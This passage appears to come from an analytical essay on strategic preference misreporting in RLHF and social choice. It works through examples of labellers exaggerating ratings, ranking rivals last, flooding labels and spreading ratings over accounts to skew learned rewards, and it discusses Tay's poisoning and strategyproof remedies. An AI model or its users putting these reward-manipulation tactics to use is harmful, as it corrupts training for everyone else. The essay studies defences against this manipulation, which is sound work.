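So far the employer has been trying to make people equal, which standard RLHF does not do. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes RLHF as learning a reward that adds up all users' utilities, where a person's utility is a number for how much they value an outcome. It justifies adding them with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences meet some standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society has to rank options by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem takes those utilities as given, but a developer has to get them from people's reports.

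The formula x/c is too simple here, because the sum would be largest if all 100 units went to whoever had the lower c. A more realistic formula is a√x, in which each extra unit adds less welfare than the one before and a measures how much a person gets out of a given amount. An expensive taste now means a low a. If Ann and Ben both have a = 1 and get 50 units each, each has a welfare of √50, or about 7.1.

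The sum is largest when one more unit would add equally to either person's welfare. Since an extra unit adds about a/(2√x), the shares must satisfy

x(Ben) / x(Ann) = (a(Ben) / a(Ann))²

If Ben's employer wants the largest sum of welfare, Ben gets 90 of the 100 units by claiming a = 3, nine times as much as Ann, and only 10 by claiming a = 1/3. If the employer wants equal welfare, these results are reversed, because someone with a = 1/3 needs nine times as much as Ann to be as well off. Ben therefore gets more by claiming that he is hard to please when his employer wants equality, and that he benefits a lot from each extra unit when his employer wants the largest sum.

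If his taste really does become more expensive, so that a falls to 1/3, his welfare on an equal share of 50 units drops from 7.1 to 2.4. The sum rule then cuts his share to 10 units, which lowers his welfare to 1.1 and raises Ann's to 9.5. This is the double loss that Kaplow describes.

*FairFRESH* (2026) proves the same reversal for a system that recommends food to households. When the system maximises the sum, one member of a household gets a food worth 0.1 to them if they report honestly, and one worth 0.3 if they double all the values they report. When the system instead maximises the welfare of whoever is worse off, a member can gain by halving their reported values. In another example, halving raises what a person gets from 0.7 to 0.8.

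In Ann and Ben's case, maximising the welfare of the worst off leads to equal welfare, because moving units to whoever has less welfare always raises the minimum. Some researchers have proposed training language models this way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, rewards misreports. In its example, answer A is worth 1/2 to each of two labellers, while answer B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. With honest reports, the method picks A. But if the first labeller falsely reports that A is worth only 0.3 to them, the lowest reported value is higher for B than for A. The method then picks B, which gives the first labeller 3/4 instead of 1/2.

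To exploit such a system, a person needs to know which rule it uses. Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that his employer wants equality or the largest sum. If he claims a = 3, he gets either 90 units or 10, and his average welfare is 6.3. If he is honest, his welfare is 7.1 in both cases. No other exaggeration of a does better than honesty, so some uncertainty about the rule discourages this kind of lie. He also needs a way to express how strongly he feels, which is possible on a rating scale but mostly not in a single choice between two answers.

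### Utility monsters, real and pretended

The philosopher Robert Nozick criticised utilitarianism by imagining an extreme case of a real difference in the value of a: a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from every sacrifice than other people lose by making it. A utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything. In the group of 100 people with 5,000 units, suppose Ben really has a = 30 and everyone else has a = 1. The sum is largest when Ben gets about 4,505 units and each of the others gets 5.

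Equal welfare also has a monster, but this one is almost impossible to satisfy. Under the earlier formula x/c, Ben would get the same 4,505 units if he needed 901 times as many as anyone else to reach the same welfare.

Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that such a creature's life would have to go millions of times better than anyone's we know, which we cannot imagine. But Ben gets his units because each extra one adds so much to his welfare, which can be true even if his life goes badly overall. If we subtract 3,000 from his welfare, he becomes by far the worst-off person in the group. He still gets 4,505 units, because subtracting a constant does not change which division has the largest sum. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls this property zero independence.

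A pretended monster is easy to imagine. Ben only has to report a = 30 when his real a is 1. His welfare is then 67, and everyone else's falls to 2.2. Total welfare is 289, but it would have been 707 if he had told the truth. A committed utilitarian can accept the result with a real monster as strange but correct, because the total goes up, but has as much reason as anybody to complain about a pretended one, which cuts the total by more than half.

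### When the rule multiplies welfare

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two people who bargain should choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains, compared with what each would have if they failed to agree. If Ann and Ben would get nothing without an agreement, this means maximising

a(Ann)√x(Ann) × a(Ben)√x(Ben)

Tripling Ben's a triples this product for every possible division, so the same division still gives the largest product. He gets 50 units whether his a is 3 or 1/3, and whether that value is real or pretended.

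Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates this with a country that wants to join the European Union. The two sides negotiate the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods. If the country's payoff is the tariff t and the EU's is 1 − t, both the product rule and the equal-gains rule set the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the EU's payoff doesn't change the tariff under the product rule. Under the equal-gains rule, the EU now seems to gain more from every concession, so the tariff rises to 2/3, which the EU likes less.

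The standard theory of choice gives a reason to ignore how much people say they gain. In that theory, the numbers represent only what a person would choose, and doubling them all represents the same choices. They have no natural unit, so comparing Ben's 3 with Ann's 1 requires a further assumption. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues that when preferences are private, we should expect any repeated scheme that keeps people truthful not to depend on scale, and takes this as a reason to favour the product rule.

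This protection can also block compensation for real needs. If the greater need of the blind child in Dworkin's example appears only as a lower a, the child gets nothing extra under the product rule. An employer who wants to compensate such needs has to let scale matter, and then has to find out whose needs are real.

Ben can still gain under the product rule by misreporting the shape of his welfare curve. His real welfare is √x, so each unit adds less than the last. Suppose he claims it is x, so that the hundredth unit adds as much as the first. The product is then largest when he gets 67 units and Ann gets 33, and his true welfare rises from 7.1 to 8.2.

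In bargaining theory, the shape of this curve also represents a person's attitude to risk. Someone whose welfare levels off quickly would rather have 50 units for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing, so the risk that talks will fail matters more to them. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied bargainers who lie about their curves. Kıbrıs reports that each bargainer does best by claiming the straightest curve they can, whatever the other claims. When they are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

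That result depends on a limit to what people may claim. They can pretend that their appetite never fades, but not that it grows with every unit. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why someone willing to lie would respect this limit. In one example, the more cautious of two bargainers would get a third of the goods if both reported honestly, and half if both lied within the limit. Without the limit, that bargainer might get anything from a quarter to a half, and whoever can commit to a claim first has an advantage.

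Rescaling people's reports can extend the product rule's protection to other rules. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares rescaling to giving each voter one vote. Suppose the employer rescales all reports so that getting all 100 units counts as a welfare of 1 for everybody. Ben can then no longer gain by exaggerating a, but he can still pretend that his appetite never fades, which gets him 62 units under equal welfare and 75 under the sum rule.

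Finally, Ben could claim that the assistant is useless to him until he has 20 units. His welfare would then be √(x − 20), and without any rescaling he would get 60 units under all three rules. The claim describes an expensive taste, since he would need more than Ann to reach any given welfare, but the sum rule rewards it. Kaplow's argument that utilitarians would penalise expensive tastes applies only to tastes that make extra resources less useful. More generally, Kaplow's *Optimal Policy with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that when a government cannot observe how people's preferences differ, even the direction in which it should adjust its policies depends on many subtle factors.

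The table compares the three rules with equal shares when an expensive taste lowers a to 1/3. Ann and Ben each start with 50 units and a welfare of 7.1.

| Rule | Ben really acquires the taste | Ben makes a false claim | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | He gets 90 units, and his welfare falls to 3.2 | Claiming a = 1/3 gets him 90 units and a welfare of 9.5 | Both pay for a real taste; Ann pays for a lie |
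| Largest sum | He gets 10 units, and his welfare falls to 1.1 | Claiming a = 3 gets him 90 units and a welfare of 9.5 | Ben pays for a real taste, and Ann gains from it; Ann pays for a lie |
| Largest product | He keeps 50 units, and his welfare falls to 2.4 | Exaggerating a gets him nothing; claiming that his appetite never fades gets him 67 units and a welfare of 8.2 | Ben pays for a real taste; Ann pays for a lie about his appetite |
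| Equal shares | He keeps 50 units, and his welfare falls to 2.4 | No claim changes his share | Ben pays for a real taste; a lie costs nobody anything |

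## How an exaggerated report changes a learned reward

Ben's employer puts the numbers he reports straight into a formula, but an AI developer usually has to estimate such numbers from people's feedback. How much of an exaggeration ends up in the fitted reward depends on the kind of feedback and on how the developer combines it.

### Ratings

Suppose people rate answers from 0 to 100, and the developer fits a reward function by minimising the squared error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with enough data this method gives each answer its average utility, if people's ratings equal their utilities. Otherwise, it gives the average rating. Someone who supplies a fifth of an answer's ratings can therefore raise its reward by 8 points by rating it 100 instead of 60.

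Honest ratings can also mislead. In Dworkin's example, Jack and Jill judge their lives on a scale from "total failure" to "very great success". Jack may see a vast difference between "great success" and "very great success", while Jill sees hardly any. A developer who turns the labels into equally spaced numbers will treat the last step as equally important to both.

People may also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose Ann rates answer A at 80 and answer B at 20, while two colleagues rate A at 45 and B at 55. A has the higher average, 57 against 43. If the colleagues care as much as Ann but avoid extreme numbers, this is the wrong result. The developer can correct it by rescaling each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 100. B then wins by 67 to 33. But if Ann cares six times as much as each colleague, the original averages were right, and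 rescaling removes the evidence that she cares more. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which is true.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates two numbers for each rater: a slope, which is how many points they add for each extra unit of reward, and an offset, which is how high they rate in general. Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by people from 75 countries. Using a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 raters, instead of the same two numbers for everyone, reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. To combine ratings from different people, a developer could subtract each person's offset and divide by their slope. This would not solve the problem with Jack's and Jill's labels, because dividing by a slope changes all the steps on a person's scale by the same factor.

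Dividing by the slope also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel, and subtracting the offset removes any real difference in how satisfied they are. If Jill gives low ratings because of her philosophy, ignoring her offset seems right. But a user whose language the assistant handles badly will also give low ratings, and that user has a real disadvantage. Ignoring offsets matters a great deal to a developer who wants people to be equally satisfied, but not to one who only wants the largest sum.

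Dworkin considers whether Jack and Jill could avoid the problem by comparing their present lives with the best or worst lives they can imagine. Suppose both now have lives worth 50. Jack can imagine lives worth anything from 0 to 100, and Jill only lives worth 45 to 55. Compared with the worst life, Jill seems worse off, because she is only 5 above it and Jack is 50 above it. Compared with the best life, Jack seems worse off, because he is 50 below it and Jill is only 5 below it. If we use both ends of the range, they are equal, each halfway up. But then Jack decides that with enough resources he could explain the origin of the universe, and that this life would be worth 1,000. His present life falls to 5% of his range, although nothing in it has changed. Dworkin sees no reason to give him money for this. A user could similarly try to seem badly served by claiming to have a much better assistant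 in mind.

Even when the developer rescales everyone's ratings, people can gain by lowering their rating of a rival answer. Suppose Ben honestly rates three answers at 100, 60 and 0, and Ann rates the same three at 50, 100 and 0. The second answer wins with a total of 160, against 150 for the first. If Ben rates the second answer 0 instead of 60, his favourite wins by 150 to 100. Rescaling doesn't prevent this because both people's ratings already run from 0 to 100.

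### Comparisons between two answers

In a made-up example, Ben, Ann and three colleagues compare many pairs of answers, each with one answer in style A and one in style B. Ben prefers A by a reward gap of 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model he picks A 73% of the time when he is honest. The other four prefer B by the same gap, so they pick A 27% of the time.

The developer could fit a separate reward for each person and add up the five gaps. With honest labels, Ben's gap favors A by 1 and the other four favor B by a total of 4, so B wins. Suppose Ben now picks A 99% of the time, even when he thinks the answer in style B is better. The gap that best explains his labels is then ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. This is more than the other four gaps combined, so A wins.

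The developer could instead pool all the labels and fit one reward to them, ignoring who gave each label. Ben's exaggeration then raises A's share of the labels from 36% to 41%, so B still gets the higher reward.

| How often Ben picks A | His fitted gap | Sum of separate gaps | A's share of pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (honest) | 1.0 | −3.0, so B wins | 36%, so B wins |
| 99% | 4.6 | +0.6, so A wins | 41%, so B wins |
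| 100% | No finite value | A wins, unless the developer limits the gap | 41.5%, so B wins |

Pooling limits Ben's influence to his fifth of the labels. Researchers have proposed fitting each person's reward separately because pooling can give minorities too little weight, but separate fitting also lets one person fake a very strong preference. Ben's labels would look the same if he really preferred A by 4.6. In that case, the sum of the gaps would rightly favour A, and pooling would give the wrong result.

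Ben can still overturn the pooled result when the others are nearly indifferent. If the other four preferred B by only 0.4, they would pick A about 40% of the time. A would then get 47% of the pooled labels if Ben answered honestly and 52% if he always picked A.

When Ben always picks A, a larger gap always fits his labels slightly better, so the fitted gap grows without limit. To prevent this, developers limit the size of rewards or add a penalty for large ones. With a limit of 3 on each person's gap, Ben could not outweigh four people who each prefer B by 1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that one strategic labeller can ruin a policy, and the possible damage in that proof is proportional to the limit the paper puts on rewards. But a limit also reduces the influence of people who honestly feel strongly. If it is so low that everyone's gap reaches it, adding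 up the gaps is the same as counting how many people prefer each option.

A limit does not stop all misreports either. In an example from the same paper, two labellers each care about a different feature of an answer. Answer C has half a unit of both features, while answer D has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. C has the larger total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller, who doesn't care about the second feature, pretends to dislike it as much as they like the first, C's total falls to 0.5. D then wins, and the labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Scaling down the labeller's two weights until the square root of the sum of their squares is back to its honest value doesn't prevent this, because D still wins by 0.53 to 0.5.

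### Strong feelings and steady labels

The Bradley-Terry model treats people who contradict themselves as having weak preferences, but they may just be tired or careless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more general model that multiplies the difference in utility by a "rationality parameter". In this model, someone with a utility gap of 4.6 and a parameter of 1 gives the same labels as someone with a gap of 1 and a parameter of 4.6, so their labels don't show whether they feel strongly or are just very consistent.

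Giving inconsistent people less weight can also change the result, because their opinions may differ from those of consistent people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the more consistent half of a group of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators' demographics, ideology and psychology explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

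Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe exactly how much influence someone like Ben keeps after pooling. They assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. On average, people then fare as well as if the model answered each question by picking a labeller at random, in proportion to their shares of the labels, and copying that labeller's choice. Ben has a fifth of the labels, so such a model would copy him on a fifth of the questions. Exaggerating raises his chance of picking A on those questions from 73% to 99%, which would add about 5 percentage points to the overall chance that the model picks A.

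A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer would still choose B, and Ben would have gained nothing. But if the model varies its answers, every further exaggeration helps him a little. The incentive disappears only when people already pick their preferred answer every time, because they can't exaggerate any further. If all five did this in the example, A would get 20% of the labels.

### Comparisons among several answers

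With more than two answers, people can also gain by lying about how they rank them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled fitting ranks answers by their Borda count when something missing from the data, such as the labeller's identity, affects people's choices. The Borda count, named after a voting rule, is an answer's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

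The result follows from how the model fits the data. Without a penalty on large rewards, the best fit predicts as many total wins for each answer as it actually received. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins because it has a better chance against every opponent. So the answers with the most wins must have the highest rewards, regardless of who preferred them or how strongly.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, red comes first with 7 wins, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, even though three of the five people like blue best.

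The three who like blue can change this by pretending to like red least, picking green whenever they see red and green. If one of them does this, red and blue tie at 6. If two do, blue wins with 6 against 5 for red and 4 for green. They don't have to claim strong feelings, so a limit on the size of rewards would not stop this.

This can go badly wrong if the others respond. Suppose all three pretend to like red least, and the two who like red then put green first to stop blue from winning. Green wins with 7 comparisons to blue's 6, even though three of the five like green least and nobody likes it best.

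To lie about the order, a labeller also needs to know which rivals could beat their favourite. That is easy with three colours, but a labeller who sees a few pairs out of millions of possible answers may have little idea. They could more easily mark down a general style or political slant that they expect to be popular. The people who choose the pairs also influence the result. If they never paired green with anything, blue would beat red by 3 to 2, and labellers could no longer lie about the order.

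*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy later found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry fit so that it respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking when there is a consistent one. With this reweighting, blue would win in the colour example without anyone lying, because majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green.

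### Preferences that really are strong

The Borda count depends on how people rank answers, so it gives little weight to unusually strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it raises average welfare by 3.2 units. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the labels favour the answer without the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

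The low-income students already pick the information every time, so they have no honest way to show how much they need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But when people disagree about every answer to a similar degree, pooled fitting usually does rank answers by average utility. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

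Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same weakness in rules that draw a labeller at random. In theory, if a few people care a great deal and most weakly prefer the opposite, such a rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. In real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because people's preferences did not conflict in this way.

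Inconsistent labels can help here. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average utility of the Borda winner with the best that any answer could achieve. If utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer, the best answer is at most

((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

times as good. This is about 1.2 when β is 1, but 25 when β is 10. Someone who sometimes picks the other answer shows how close the two are for them, whereas someone who never does only shows which one they prefer. Unfortunately, this is also what lets Ben pretend that the two styles are further apart for him than they really are.

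A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version attributed 47% of the variation in utility to missing information when they combined the two sets of labels, but only 11% for helpfulness alone and 23% for harmlessness alone. The method doesn't show whether the disagreement is honest. When they scored answers to trick prompts by the bottom of the predicted range, another version preferred the harmful answer in 13% of cases instead of 32%. If a developer used this scoring to settle disagreements, a small group that always rejected an answer could pull its score down, however much everyone else liked it.

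### Giving more feedback

Ben can also gain influence by giving more labels. In the example with two styles, if he labels honestly but gives four times as many labels as each colleague, he supplies half of all the labels and A ties with B. With five times as many, A gets 53% and wins. If he also picks A 99% of the time, twice as many labels as each colleague are enough for A to win.

Developers who collect feedback from users rather than hiring labellers may have this problem even if no one intends it. Users of Meta's chatbot rarely give hearts, so someone who gave one to every tenth message would do so at about a hundred times the average rate. They may just be enthusiastic, but their tastes will still get more weight if the developer pools the data.

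Fitting a separate reward for each person and counting everyone once removes most of this advantage, but some remains when the developer penalises large rewards, because more labels can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the developer adds half the sum of the squared rewards to the total fitting error, and Ben always picks A. His fitted gap is then about 2.1 after 10 labels, 3.9 after 100 and 5.8 after 1,000.

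When ratings are corrected for how each person uses the scale, someone who exaggerates can keep more of the advantage by giving fewer ratings. Raj moves each person's slope towards the average when there are too few ratings to estimate it well. Suppose the average slope is 1 and Ben stretches his ratings to a slope of 3. If 6 ratings are only enough to move the estimate halfway from 1 to 3, the developer divides his ratings by 2, and they still count 1.5 times as much as they should. After 54 ratings, the estimate would be 2.8, removing nearly all of his advantage. Ben could keep the advantage by spreading those 54 ratings over nine accounts, with 6 on each.

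A developer can limit how much feedback each person gives only if it knows who they are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible for ordinary anonymous users. It proposes using differences in performance between models to decide which users' labels to keep and how to weight them. This should help against people who click at random, but Ben would probably pass this filter, since he can choose the better answer whenever style is not at stake and exaggerate only in the comparisons he cares about.

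## What can be proved about feedback rules that reward honesty

Ben can gain by lying under most of the rules described so far. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no cleverer rule would solve this problem for voting. Suppose a group uses a rule to pick one of three or more options, any of which could win, and its members may rank the options in any order. If the rule doesn't use chance and nobody can ever gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular person's favourite.

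The theorem shows that under any other rule, there is at least one situation in which somebody would do better to lie. It doesn't show that people can often gain by lying, or that they would know how. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, because a majority vote gives nobody a reason to vote for the one they like less. With a third option, people can gain by ranking a strong rival last, as the people who liked blue did with red.

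Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must amount to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets one person choose from a fixed menu or always picks between the same two options. Such a lottery can be quite fair. For example, a company could draw one user at random and do whatever that user prefers. Everyone would then have a reason to name their real favourite, since their answer matters only if they are drawn.

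These theorems assume that people may have any preferences, that no money changes hands, that lying itself carries no penalty and that nobody can check the reports. Most proposals for honest feedback drop one of these assumptions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues restrict people's preferences by assuming that an AI system makes many separate choices between two options, and that a person's welfare is the sum of what they get from each. A majority vote on every choice is then strategyproof. Ben can't gain by claiming a stronger preference, because a vote records only which option he prefers. More generally, they show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu, where other people's reports determine which AI behaviours are available to Ben, and he gets the one his own report ranks highest.

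Ignoring how strongly people feel can greatly reduce the average gain, as it did in the Pell Grant example. Under a majority vote, the AI would never mention the grant. If it followed a randomly drawn user, it would mention the grant a fifth of the time, for an average gain of 0.64 units instead of the 3.2 from always mentioning it.

### How much welfare honesty can cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies Gibbard's results to AI training. In its model, each of k labellers compares n pairs of answers. Every answer has a list of known features, such as clarity or humour, and each labeller has a weight for every feature. The reward that labeller i gets from an answer is

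r = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Labellers choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. A dishonest labeller picks false weights and labels as a person with those weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labellers, where a policy is a way of answering every prompt. A training method is strategyproof if false weights never raise a labeller's own expected reward, whatever the other labellers do.

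The paper proves that two existing methods fail this test, using the MaxMin-RLHF example and the two-feature example described earlier. It also shows how much harm one lying labeller can do. To put numbers on its example, suppose ten labellers care only about clarity and an eleventh cares only about wordplay, all with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for clarity and zero for everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 for wordplay and 0.995 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. A is worth 9.9 in total and B only 0.1. But if the eleventh labeller claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10, B's apparent total rises to 9.95 and B wins, so the liar gains 0.1 while the other ten lose 9.9 between them.

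This labeller has claimed a strong taste for something worthless to them because it comes with something they want. As with Ben's labels, a limit on what people can claim would prevent the worst of the damage. If the maximum weight were 1, A would still win easily.

A strategyproof method would prevent such lies, but the paper proves that with k labellers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. In the proof, every answer has its own feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order and Gibbard's results apply. Those results allow only certain rules to be strategyproof, and some preferences make these rules do badly.

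Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. All five value a sixth answer, a compromise, at 0.99. The compromise is worth 4.95 in total, but a rule that follows one labeller, whether fixed or chosen at random, picks an answer worth about a fifth of that. A rule that chooses between two answers can pick the compromise only if it is one of the two, and the pair has to be fixed before anyone's preferences are known. If there are thousands of possible compromises, the pair will almost certainly not include the right one.

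Drawing a labeller at random does achieve this 1/k on average if no answer has negative value for anyone. Each labeller has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite answer, which is worth at least as much to them as any compromise.

For a company with a million users, following a randomly chosen person guarantees only one millionth of the best possible welfare, which is useless. But this bound describes the worst case, in which each person's favourite option is worthless to everyone else and a nearly perfect compromise exists. Following a random person lost much less welfare in the real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied.

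### Taking the median

To do better than 1/k, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds assumptions and proposes a method based on medians. The method estimates each labeller's weights separately, then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers a range of plausible weights for each labeller and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

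In the earlier example with two styles, Ben is the only one of five people who prefers style A, and the median preference is 1 in favour of style B. The median stays the same whether he claims to prefer A by 1, 4.6 or 100. He could move it only by claiming a preference on the other side of it, which would push it further from what he wants. An average, by contrast, moves a little with every exaggeration.

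The proof assumes that the model can have any combination of features, each as high or as low as its range allows. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the feature's median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. If the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly, this rule is a majority vote on each feature and is exactly strategyproof.

This assumption rules out many cases in which people compete. For instance, a short reply might have room for only one of a worked example and a summary, and the developer might pick whichever has the higher median value.

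| | Worked example | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Ann | 5 | 1 |
| A colleague | 1 | 2.5 |
| Median if Ben is honest | 3 | 2.5 |
| Median if Ben claims the example is worth 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

If Ben is honest, the worked example wins and he gets 3, but he can get 4 by claiming that the worked example is worthless, which makes the summary win. The same problem can arise whenever more of one feature means less of another, as it does when training limits how far a model can change.

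The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. This affects the paper's other main result, that the method approaches the policy with the highest average welfare as the numbers of labellers and labels grow. The proof relies on the median of many people's weights being close to their average. This is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares far more than everyone else. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on mentioning the grant is +3.2, but the median is −1 however many users the developer asks.

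With a limited number of labels, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can change who is in the middle. If there are d features, the most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ√(d/n)

Four times as many labels per person would therefore halve this limit. The factor κ is smaller when the examples a labeller sees give good evidence about every policy the model might end up with, not just the best one, since a lie could lead to any of the others. Labellers can't change κ by lying, because it depends on which examples they see and not on how they label them.

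The loss of average welfare has a limit that grows with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term falls as the number of labellers grows, but the second rises, because the method estimates every labeller's weights separately. To halve both terms, a developer would need four times as many labellers and 64 times as many labels from each. These are upper limits, so the method may need less data in practice. Still, it seems better suited to a small panel of paid labellers than to users who give occasional feedback.

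### When lying has a cost

Clicking on a false rating takes no more effort than clicking on a true one. When people instead reveal their preferences by what they do for themselves, they have to give up some of what they want in order to lie. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people whose preferences it has to infer. The people act first and keep whatever they earn. The machine infers their preferences from those actions and then tries to maximise their total welfare.

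For example, suppose five people pick fruit for themselves. A robot then spends a day picking one kind of fruit for all of them, whichever kind the most people seem to prefer. Two prefer apples and two prefer pears. The fifth, Ben, likes plums best. The robot's day of picking is worth 10 to him if it picks plums, 8 if it picks pears and nothing if it picks apples.

If Ben picks plums, the robot has to toss a coin between apples and pears, which is worth 4 to him on average. If he picks for only one day, he does better to pretend that he prefers pears. He then gets 8 from his own work and 8 from the robot's, for a total of 16 instead of 14. But if he picks for five days, he has to pick pears on at least three of them to fool the robot. He loses 6 by doing this and gains only 4, so he does better to pick plums.

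A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives a general condition. Let M be the most that the machine's actions could be worth to anyone, and let γ be the smallest amount a person can lose by not choosing what is best for them. If people's own work matters β times as much to them as the machine's, honesty is always their best policy when

β > M/γ

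When βγ is greater than M, lying makes a person worse off, because a lie loses them at least βγ and gains them at most M. When βγ is smaller, the loss from lying still helps to discourage it. In a simple vote by three people on three options, the calculated share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to lie is a third when only the machine's choice matters, and a ninth when people's own results matter equally.

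The threshold can be very high. If the robot picked fruit for 100 days instead of one, a successful lie would gain Ben 400, and he would have to pick for about 400 days before lying stopped benefiting him. In a simulation with two people in a small grid world, the strategic one had reason to be honest only when their own work counted over 100 times as much as the robot's. This is a serious limitation, because companies train AI models to do far more work than the people who provided the training data ever will.

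Watching what people choose for themselves also reveals little besides their favourites. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ann, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option has the highest total, but neither of them would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people for each option only the first time they choose it, so that they then move on to their next favourite. This reveals how they rank the options, though not exactly how much they like each one.

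They also discuss Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from people's messages, and pranksters took less than a day to teach it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had read messages from people's work accounts, because writing such things at work has consequences.

A satisfaction rating usually affects the user only through its effect on the AI, so β is zero. If Ben rates his satisfaction at 17 when it is really 50, he enjoys the assistant's last answer just as much. A system trained on stated satisfaction therefore can't rely on lies hurting the user who tells them. The developer could instead look at which of two drafts Ben sends to a client. If he sent the worse one to mislead the assistant, he would damage his own work.

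### Charging people for their influence

Charging money is another way to discourage lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, that share one fine-tuned language model. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model representing its preferences. The provider adds up the groups' rewards, weighted by size, and subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

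The provider also rescales all reward models, which stops a group from gaining by multiplying all its rewards. Even so, Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain by lying if it likes some answers better than others but sees at least a little value in all of them. Whatever the other groups report, it can do so by understating the value of its least favourite answer.

Their solution adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard idea in auction theory. Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose the five people in the example with two styles measure their preferences in pounds. Ben prefers style A by £1, and each of the others prefers B by £1. If Ben claims to prefer A by £4.60, A wins and the others lose £4 in total. He has to pay £4 for a change worth £1 to him. If he really preferred A by £4.60, he would pay £4 and be 60p better off.

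The payment therefore makes Ben reveal whether his preference is strong, which his labels could not show. It also makes him pay for what his taste takes from other people, much as Dworkin thinks he should. But Dworkin would first give everyone an equal share of resources. The theorem assumes that each person's utility is the value of the model to them minus what they pay. If some people are much richer than others, their willingness to pay reflects their wealth as much as their preferences. The students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, for example, are probably the least able to pay.

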